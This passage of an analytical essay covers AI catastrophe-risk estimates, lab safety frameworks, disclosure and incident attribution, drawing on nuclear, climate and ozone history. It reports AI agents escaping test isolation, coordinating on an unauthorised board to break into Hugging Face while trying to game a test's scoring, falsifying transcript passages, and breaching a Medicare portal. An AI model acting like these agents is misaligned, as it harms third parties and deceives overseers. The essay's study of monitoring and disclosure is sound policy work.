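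| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Breaches during tests, judging by the timing | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | Some cyber features of GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating | Threshold |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model got past network isolation | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Probably a test result |
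| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next flagship model | Concern about the industry's pace | None of these |

None of the reasons in the table is a probability of catastrophe.

### "Low", "very low" and "cannot rule out"

The version history on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy itself calls only for reasoning and conclusions about the level of risk. Anthropic's risk reports use ratings such as "low" and "very low", as do its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

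Readers can take a rating such as "very low" to mean widely different probabilities. Suppose a disease outbreak would kill 10 million people. Someone who reads "very low" as one chance in 1,000 per year would expect an average of 10,000 deaths a year, while someone who reads it as one in a million would expect 10. Both could agree with the rating, yet the first would probably want much more spent on prevention.

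A rating in words can still be useful if the company applies it consistently, because when it changes from "very low" to "low", readers learn that the company's staff think the danger has grown. The biologists at Asilomar also ranked dangers without calculating them, but they required a particular type of laboratory for each rank. Anthropic's policy does not require different safeguards for "low" than for "very low". The chief executive and the policy's officer decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and they do not have to state how much risk would be too much.

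Capability thresholds have a similar problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The higher threshold, read literally, seemed to cover many existing models, since they already gave "significant help" to people working on such weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold so that a model meets it only if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

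The new wording may well describe the danger better. But the company changed the threshold when models appeared to meet its literal terms, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was correcting the threshold or relaxing it. Aviation regulators avoid some of this difficulty because manufacturers don't write the limits their aircraft must meet.

Probability enters these decisions only when a company judges how likely a model is to have an ability, as OpenAI does when it says it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical. Suppose OpenAI's staff thought there was a 20% chance that Astra was Critical. A company that waited for proof would carry on as before, while one that acts unless it can rule the level out would add safeguards. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra, and with biology in 2025, but has not said how low the chance must be for it to consider a level ruled out.

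Anthropic has faced the same question about automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for that ability, but said that confidently ruling the ability out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

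### Safety cases

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a set of practices for reinforcement learning and said it was working towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have long written them. In a safety case, the developer starts by claiming that the model is safe and must support that claim, whereas under a capability threshold staff first ask whether the model is dangerous.

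The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for training. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, isolate them from outside systems, and monitor them so that an alert can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop further work if this happens more often than a set limit. The guidelines cover only training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

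OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new kinds of complexity. By 18 November it said it had introduced them. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

A safety case can include probabilities, as reactor studies do, or rely on words. OpenAI's practice of having its strongest models try to escape from their test environments could supply some data. Suppose 10,000 attempts all fail. As with the Moon's survival of cosmic rays, this excludes, with 95% confidence, only an escape rate above about 3 in 10,000. If models made a million equally determined attempts during training, up to

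1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

escapes would still be consistent with the evidence. Most training sessions involve no such attempt, so the real number should be far lower, but a developer would need to estimate how often attempts occur. Even then, the result would be the probability of an escape and not of a catastrophe, which depends on what the model does next and whether anyone can stop it.

### The New York hearing

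At a hearing on 5 October 2026, the New York City Council directly asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google how big the risk from AI is. The council was considering a package of AI bills and had called all 51 members to the hearing, its first of that kind since 2022. According to the summary in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), the companies could not say.

Former employees were more willing to give estimates. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had alarmed Congress the month before, said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Gioino's account gives no end date for either estimate. Turner had left in June after Google signed a Pentagon contract he opposed. Company conduct contributed to both resignations, so a high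 estimate was probably not the only reason for either.

The companies' answer fits their frameworks, which do not require them to calculate the total risk. It could also reflect uncertainty, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate that risk, or legal caution, since a number could later contradict a reassuring public statement. Whatever the reason, council members could not compare the companies' estimates with the benefits they expected from AI, although Anthropic's policy commits it to explaining whether those benefits justify the risks.

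Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told the council that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. If he is right, the company's tests missed a danger that the incident revealed, and any risk estimate based on them would have been too low.

### Numbers in advance or failures afterwards

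One reading of these events is that numbers had their influence before 2026, when the companies wrote their thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm determined which abilities the company would test for, and its staff knew from the Critical threshold what to look for in Astra. OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.5 in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, so it did not need an accident in order to act. On this view, a published probability would add little, just as an engineer can follow a building code without calculating the chance of an earthquake.

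Engineers base building codes partly on earthquake records, which weakens the comparison with AI thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found little justification for the AI thresholds, and when they tried to derive one themselves, they ended up with a test of ability. There is good evidence that estimates of the severity of harm shaped the frameworks, but poor evidence that estimates of its probability did. No company has published a calculation in which a higher chance of catastrophe would have lowered the threshold.

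Companies may instead respond mostly to failures they have seen. The timing of the July and September pauses, which began soon after incidents, supports this, as does the timing of Anthropic's measures in August. OpenAI also changed its general approach. It now monitors every internal use of frontier models with tools and conducts frontier training without live internet access, and it cites the attack as the reason not to rely on isolation alone. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

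Companies do not hold back only because of failures. Tests of Astra led to separate restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased because it had not met a safety standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, as saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". That could refer to risk that staff see in test results or in accidents.

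When a model reached a threshold without an incident, OpenAI usually added safeguards or limited access and kept working. Broad halts to training came after incidents. The August pause is the only one that OpenAI attributed to both a threshold and an incident. The first restrictions on research began before the finding about Astra, which suggests that the attack mattered more to the timing of the pause. OpenAI might still have paused if the tests had come first, because its framework called for a halt at the Critical level. A broad pause after a test result, with no recent incident, would be much stronger evidence that thresholds can stop a company's work. For a catastrophe estimate to have the same effect, a company would have to set a limit on the probability of catastrophe, calculate that a model exceeded it, and stop for that reason.

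## Who holds the estimate and who can check it

If an AI company calculated that one of its models was too likely to cause a catastrophe, people outside the company might never hear about it. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and largely decide for themselves what to publish about the risks they pose.

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in an estimate they haven't seen. Kent could criticise Brookhaven's collider report because it was public, but LA-602, the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, stayed classified for more than twenty years. Whoever holds a secret estimate can release only the parts that suit them. If nothing is released, the public can't tell whether the result was reassuring or nobody made an estimate.

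Take an invented group of 100 companies, half of which estimate how dangerous their products are. Thirty of the estimates are reassuring and 20 are alarming. The companies publish 24 of the reassuring ones and two of the alarming ones. A reader of the published estimates would find that only 2 in 26, or 8%, are alarming, when the true share is 40%. Of the 74 companies that publish nothing, 18 have an alarming estimate:

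18 ÷ 74 ≈ 24%

This is close to the 20% for all companies, so the public learns very little from a company's silence. If every company had to say whether it had made an estimate, the public would know that 24 companies were withholding one, and 18 of those 24 estimates, or 75%, would be alarming. A company with an alarming estimate therefore has a reason to hide that the estimate exists.

### The unpublished update of WASH-740

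The Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1965. Its 1957 study of reactor accidents, WASH-740, assumed a much smaller reactor than companies were now planning, and the law limiting their liability would expire in 1967. Congressman Chet Holifield, who had once cited the study against that law, asked for an update before Congress considered extending the law. The historian J. Samuel Walker describes what happened to the update in *Containing the Atom*, an official history of nuclear regulation.

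The Brookhaven scientists declined to estimate how likely a major accident was. They assumed that every safety system would fail, and one early calculation gave as many as 45,000 deaths, compared with an estimate of 3,400 in 1957. They soon dropped the death figures because these were too uncertain and likely to cause alarm. They still projected $17 billion of damage and serious contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

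The AEC wanted a low probability to go with these figures. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which had records from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. With no catastrophe in that time, the records could exclude, with 95% confidence, only a rate above

3 ÷ 1,500 = 1 in 500 per reactor-year

The firm thought the true rate was lower. Its other method, which relied partly on judgement, gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion, according to Wellock. An accident that killed 45,000 people would mean 90 expected deaths per reactor each year at a rate of one in 500, but only about one every 2,200 years at one in 100 million. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

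The commission also had conflicting uses for the study. An estimate based on working safety systems would show so little harm outside the plant that the industry would hardly need a limit on its liability, but one based on failed systems would give opponents of nuclear power an alarming figure to quote.

The AEC showed its drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, and asked how to present them. The committee recommended a brief statement. One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued for publication. He thought withholding the study would look worse because the AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that their manufacturers could not bear the risk of an accident. He later gave way. On 18 June 1965 the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress a two-page letter saying that major accidents were even less likely than before but that the damage could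 be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. The letter was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the damage had doubled or risen tenfold. Congress extended the law that year.

The commission then hid the study's existence. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to mention it. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned. Pesonen accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation* that October. The commission did not release the material until 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

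Walker thinks scientists lost little, because the update mainly confirmed that an accident at a larger reactor could do more damage. That may be true of the results, but outsiders also lost the chance to question the assumptions. A safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Brookhaven that experiments at Oak Ridge pointed to a much smaller release of radioactivity, but Brookhaven's project director knew of no data that would substantially reduce the estimated consequences. Independent scientists could have examined that disagreement in 1965. Instead, the figure of 45,000 deaths came out eight years later, after the AEC had damaged its credibility by denying that the report existed.

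### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon kept less of its research secret. Its scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s and published some of their results in journals. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every projection they could find in the company's documents with the warming that followed. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five published papers.

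Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate (63%). Several came from the same graph, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 were accurate (83%). The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those in independent studies.

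This test is easier to pass with a wide margin of error, and the two graphs that failed were among only three without one. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares each projection's error with the error from assuming no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

A skill score measures how close a model's prediction came to the warming that occurred. If a model predicted 0.25°C per decade and the world warmed by 0.20°C, the score is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 75%. Models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72% on one version of the score and 75% on another. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first version. A graph from a 1982 internal Exxon briefing, marked as proprietary and for authorised company use only, scored 82%.

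Exxon's leaders publicly dismissed climate models. Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, quote Lee Raymond, then chief executive, as saying in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation".

A company spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics had misrepresented internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. According to Scientific American, the company says the findings show only that its scientists kept pace with climate research. The company is partly right, because governments already had equally good projections from other scientists. The scores also use temperatures up to 2019, so Raymond could not have known in 1999 how accurate the projections would turn out to be. But he dismissed a kind of model that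 his company's scientists had built and called "state of the art". Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, though others can check their scores against public temperature records.

Exxon's secrecy therefore hid what the company's experts believed more than it hid the science. Secrecy could matter more for AI. Climate scientists could make their own projections from published physics, but outsiders need an AI company's permission to test a model it hasn't released. If the company withholds its risk assessment, outsiders may have nothing to replace it with.

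The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the June 2025 expert report behind SB 53, draws lessons from the oil and tobacco industries. Tobacco companies disputed the dangers of smoking for decades, despite evidence of harm and addiction from their own research. The report concludes that governments should not rely on an industry's own account of its risks, and recommends independent assessment. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because some heads of AI companies publicise the danger. Dario Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10–25%, but outsiders can't see how much of that estimate rests on evidence from inside Anthropic.

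### Who sees AI risk assessments

Companies and governments have since set up several channels for this information. The table shows who sees what through each.

| Channel | Who sees the information | What they see | Is a probability included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summaries | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Not required |
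| Reports under the EU code of practice | The EU AI Office; the public may get a summary | The risk analysis for each model and the reasons for accepting the risk | Optional; a label in words is enough |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The public, with redactions; outside reviewers in some cases | The danger that remains after safeguards | Not required; ratings such as "very low" |
| Whistleblower reports under SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities or company managers | Whatever the employee knows | Only if the employee knows of one |
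| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working within the company | Potentially unreleased models and internal decisions | None promised |

The SB 53 summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They cover models the public may not know exist, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Its yearly public report will contain anonymised information about incidents, so readers would not learn from it that a company had assessed a model as dangerous.

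Redactions are less of a problem when readers can see that something is missing. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the documents it requires them to publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. In contrast, the AEC's 1965 letter gave Congress no sign that Brookhaven had calculated figures.

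A whistleblower can reveal that a withheld estimate exists, which was the most useful thing for the public to learn in the example of the 100 companies. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who came across an alarming estimate during other work might not qualify. The act also doesn't specifically protect employees who go to a newspaper.

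Embedded evaluators could learn the most, because they would not have to wait for a summary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Four days after the essay appeared, in a letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 campaign groups called the new promises a step forward but argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be compulsory and independent. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission may lose access after finding something embarrassing, and a legal right of access would make it harder for the company to shut them out.

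### Reasons for secrecy, and tiered disclosure

Some secrecy protects the public. Attackers could use a detailed risk model of a biological attack to see which steps most often fail and decide where they need help. Publishing unrepaired software flaws, such as those GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux, would expose everyone who runs the software. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and governments classify information about nuclear weapons. In some models of technology races, developers take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got.

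Estimates can also mislead people who see only part of them. In February 1965, many delegates at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society wanted the AEC to abandon its update of WASH-740 because people so often quoted the report out of context. Their concern was reasonable, but the AEC could have published the damage and the low probability together.

Most of these are reasons to withhold an estimate's details, not its existence or general result. At the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which developers share general findings widely but give sensitive scenarios and input values only to trusted technical bodies. Each body's legal role and security clearance determine what it receives.

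Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a certain attack by multiplying the probabilities of three steps:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

A cleared reviewer sees the full calculation and realises that an attacker who completes the second step will usually have the skills for the third. She raises the last probability from 0.01 to 0.2:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

The public could then learn that the developer estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer at 1 in 500, without learning any of the steps. An official would know that the estimates differed twentyfold and could ask for more safeguards or a further review.

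It matters who controls the tiers. In December 1964 Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, proposed something resembling tiered disclosure: a short public summary without damage figures, followed some months later by a detailed report. But the AEC controlled both documents and published neither. Meanwhile, it had shown drafts to the industry, which had the most to gain from keeping them unpublished. A law could prevent this by specifying what the public must be told and giving the reviewer the right to publish a disagreement.

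Reviewers also need independence and information. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both help a developer build its risk model and later audit it. They suggested legal protection for developers who report a danger before they have fixed it, since fear of lawsuits could otherwise keep them silent. Such protection would have to be narrow, or a company could report a danger, leave it unfixed and escape responsibility. Another suggestion was a neutral body to collect reports. NASA runs one for aviation because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

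None of these arrangements would let a reviewer correct a probability the developer never calculated. If the full report describes the risk only as "very low", the reviewer can question the evidence but can't find an error like the one in the third step.

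## Tracing harm to its cause

Once an estimate is public, other people can examine its assumptions. To test it against events, they also need to know which harms AI has caused. Attribution means establishing what caused a particular harm, whose product or action that cause was, and how much worse the harm was than it would otherwise have been.

Investigators can answer some questions about the cause of a harm without answering others. After a cyberattack on a hospital, they might establish that the criminals used an AI system but not which company developed it. If they then identified the company, they might still not know whether the criminals would have succeeded without the system.

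### Why the answers matter

A regulator needs to know the cause of a harm so it can decide what to restrict, and the amount of added harm so it can judge whether a rule is worth the burden it imposes. It often doesn't need to know whose product was involved, because it can apply the same limit to every company.

Someone who sues usually needs all three answers. In an American civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, and carry out 150 with one company's model. If nothing distinguishes the extra 50 attacks from the rest, the chance that the model was behind any particular one is

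50 ÷ 150 ≈ 33%

so every victim could lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for 50 attacks. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when a claimant can't show whose product was involved. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed damages to be divided among drug makers by market share, because the claimant could not tell which of them had made the drug her mother took.

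Weak attribution also reduces a company's own incentive to take precautions. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm a year, but victims can trace only a tenth of it to the developer, which therefore expects to pay $10 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million and prevents all the harm would save society far more than it costs, but the developer would spend three times what it saved.

### Chlorine over Antarctica

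Scientists solved a problem of this kind in 1987. According to NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, they had two main explanations for the ozone hole. Either chlorine chemistry was destroying the ozone, or a change in the winds was bringing in ozone-poor air from lower down. Each explanation had some evidence, since both the chemistry and the circulation of the Antarctic air looked unusual.

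That August, about 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile (Zurer, *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*). A NASA research aircraft, the ER-2, made its first flight south on 17 August, carrying instruments designed to test the rival theories (Tuck, 2017, *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*).

The two theories predicted different amounts of chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. If chlorine was responsible, there should be a lot of chlorine monoxide where ozone was disappearing. If air from below was responsible, there should be very little, because CFCs release their chlorine only after they reach the stratosphere.

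On 23 August, the aircraft measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide south of 65°S but little change in ozone. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) reports about 800 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide there when ozone had fallen by only about 15%. By 16 September, after more sunlight had returned, NOAA's graphs show that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, and vice versa.

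The August flight made the September result much more convincing. In August, chlorine monoxide was already present while most of the ozone remained, and the ozone then disappeared from the same region. Winds alone could not easily explain that sequence, whereas a single day's measurements might only have shown two bodies of air that happened to differ in both gases. Winds still mattered because the reactions took place inside a ring of strong winds around the pole, but they were no longer a serious alternative to chlorine as the cause.

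Scientists could not tell from the flights which company's CFCs were to blame, since a molecule made by DuPont is identical to one made by Imperial Chemical Industries. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on the day of that September flight, could work without this information because it limited production in every country that joined. Scientists could estimate the added harm because British measurements over Antarctica went back to 1957, long before the hole appeared.

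### Misuse and the novice trial

When a person misuses AI, the harm added by the AI is usually the hardest part to establish. To measure it directly, an investigator would have to watch the same criminal attempt the same attack with and without AI. Real attackers also have search engines, textbooks and rival models, so the comparison changes whenever those improve.

Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless version of the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks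 that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could not reliably detect even a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

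Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For every 100 tasks at which novices would succeed without AI, they might succeed at anywhere from 26 fewer to 162 more with it. A regulator could not tell from this whether a costly safeguard would prevent much harm or none.

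There are other signs of a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial gives some reason to doubt the experts who thought that AI able to match virologists on a test would raise the yearly risk of a major epidemic fivefold. Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores on biology tests, yet their interval for the improvement in novices' success falls well short of fivefold. However, the trial measured only novices' success, while the experts were considering everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists. AI could also raise the risk by leading more people to try. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may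 help novices more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The added harm is easier to judge when AI agents act without an attacker directing them, because without the agents there would have been no attack. The difficulty is finding out whose agents they were and why they attacked.

Hugging Face detected a break-in during the week of 13 July 2026 and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified autonomous AI agents as the cause but said the company did not know which model they were using. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI, which staff did not at first connect with the break-in. On 20 July they found stolen login details in files the agents had left behind, and Hugging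 Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI publicly named its models as the ones involved.

OpenAI says in that announcement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that its security team discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its side before OpenAI knew of any connection.

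OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said the model was looking for secret information to cheat on a test. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

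This evidence has limits, most of which METR discloses. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though METR reports that no important removals went unmentioned. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these agents were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that OpenAI's agents had falsified. The researchers also admit that, when choosing some of their wording, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

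They did not establish why the models behaved this way. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions (*What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, stressed how little human direction the attack had needed. Both accounts can be right, but they suggest different remedies. The company could fix its testing if the reduced safeguards were the main cause, but if training had made the model too persistent, later models might behave the same way wherever people used them. METR has since called for independent investigations into whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root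 cause investigations*).

Earlier attribution might have prevented the attack. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described. Reuters adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

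### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity.

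OpenAI waited another 30 days before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
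|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| How the victim found out | Its own monitoring, by 16 July | OpenAI's email, read on 11 September |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | 11 August |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

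Attribution in this case depended almost entirely on OpenAI, the company that had most to lose from it. OpenAI came forward, but the next developer might reasonably expect no consequences for staying silent. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting rule gives a company a reason to disclose a breach if the penalty for hiding it is large and there is some chance of being caught, for instance through a whistleblower or an audit of its logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach.

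### Can incidents test a catastrophe estimate?

A few years without a disaster say very little about a small yearly risk. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through four years is still about 96%. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1% a year and that it is practically zero. After four quiet years, the probability she gives to the 1% figure should fall from 50% to

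0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 1) ≈ 49%

Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster, with the risk unchanged throughout. AI changes so quickly that a safe year with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. For extinction, even the small change from 50% to 49% is questionable, because nobody would be alive to observe the other result.

Years without a disaster are a much better test of high risk estimates than of low ones. If the official had initially considered a 50% annual risk and zero risk equally likely, four years without a disaster would reduce the probability of the higher estimate to about 6%.

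Smaller incidents can tell people more, because they provide evidence about separate links in a risk model. Suppose that before July 2026 an analyst had given a 5% chance that agents would escape a test environment within a year, a 20% chance that their developer would then fail to notice for several days, and a 0.1% chance that they would go on to cause mass deaths:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

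After the attack on Hugging Face, the analyst might raise the chance of an escape to nearly 100% and the chance of a slow response to 50%. The result would then be

1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 1 in 2,000

which is fifty times higher. But the last number is still a guess, and agents trying to pass a test provide little evidence about it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That is a reasonable description of what it revealed about escape and coordination. It does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

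The number of known incidents is also hard to interpret. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but it found many of them because it started looking. Its review covers billions of runs, and if one run in ten million led to a breach, a billion runs would produce 100 breaches. The count could therefore rise because the agents became more dangerous, because OpenAI ran more of them, or because it searched more thoroughly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. If OpenAI searched every month's records equally carefully, it could calculate a rate per run and see whether newer models were worse.

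A developer could learn more by writing down in advance how many escapes it expects from each new model. If it predicted one escape per million runs and found ten, it would know within months that this part of its risk model was wrong, without waiting for a catastrophe.

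## How the number of actors changes the response

Even an estimate that everybody accepts may have little effect if several actors have to hold back at once. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Together the risk is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A single company that owned all five projects could remove the whole 9.6% risk by stopping them. If only one of five separate developers stops, the risk falls to 7.8%. That developer gives up its business to reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, or by even less if its customers and staff move to the other four.

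### A savings game for six players

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) tested how people behave in a similar position. Players in groups of six each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Each group had to collect €120, which the researchers would spend on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money too, depending on the group, and they knew which chance applied to them.

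A player who pays the fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain if the others pay theirs. A player who pays nothing, causing the group to fail, keeps €40 × (1 − risk) on average.

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Kept after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | Average kept after paying nothing, if the group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
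| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

At a risk of 10%, players who pay end up worse off on average, even if everyone else reliably pays too, and at 50% they gain nothing by paying. At 90%, a player in a successful group keeps five times as much, on average, as one who pays nothing and lets the group fail. Half the groups facing the 90% risk still failed, most of them narrowly. The players all knew the probability, so disagreement about it can't explain these failures.

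A lack of trust could explain them. A player who pays €20 into a fund that then fails keeps only €2 on average, compared with €4 if she had paid nothing. Suppose she thinks the other five will either pay their full €100 or fall hopelessly short. It is worth paying if

chance that the others pay > (1 − risk) ÷ risk

which comes to 11% when the risk of loss is 90%, and 67% when it is 60%. She needs that much confidence in all the others together, so she needs more in each of them as the group grows. The table assumes that players decide independently and that the target is always €20 per player.

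| Number of players | Confidence needed in each other player at 90% risk | At 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 6 | 64% | 92% |
| 20 | 89% | 98% |

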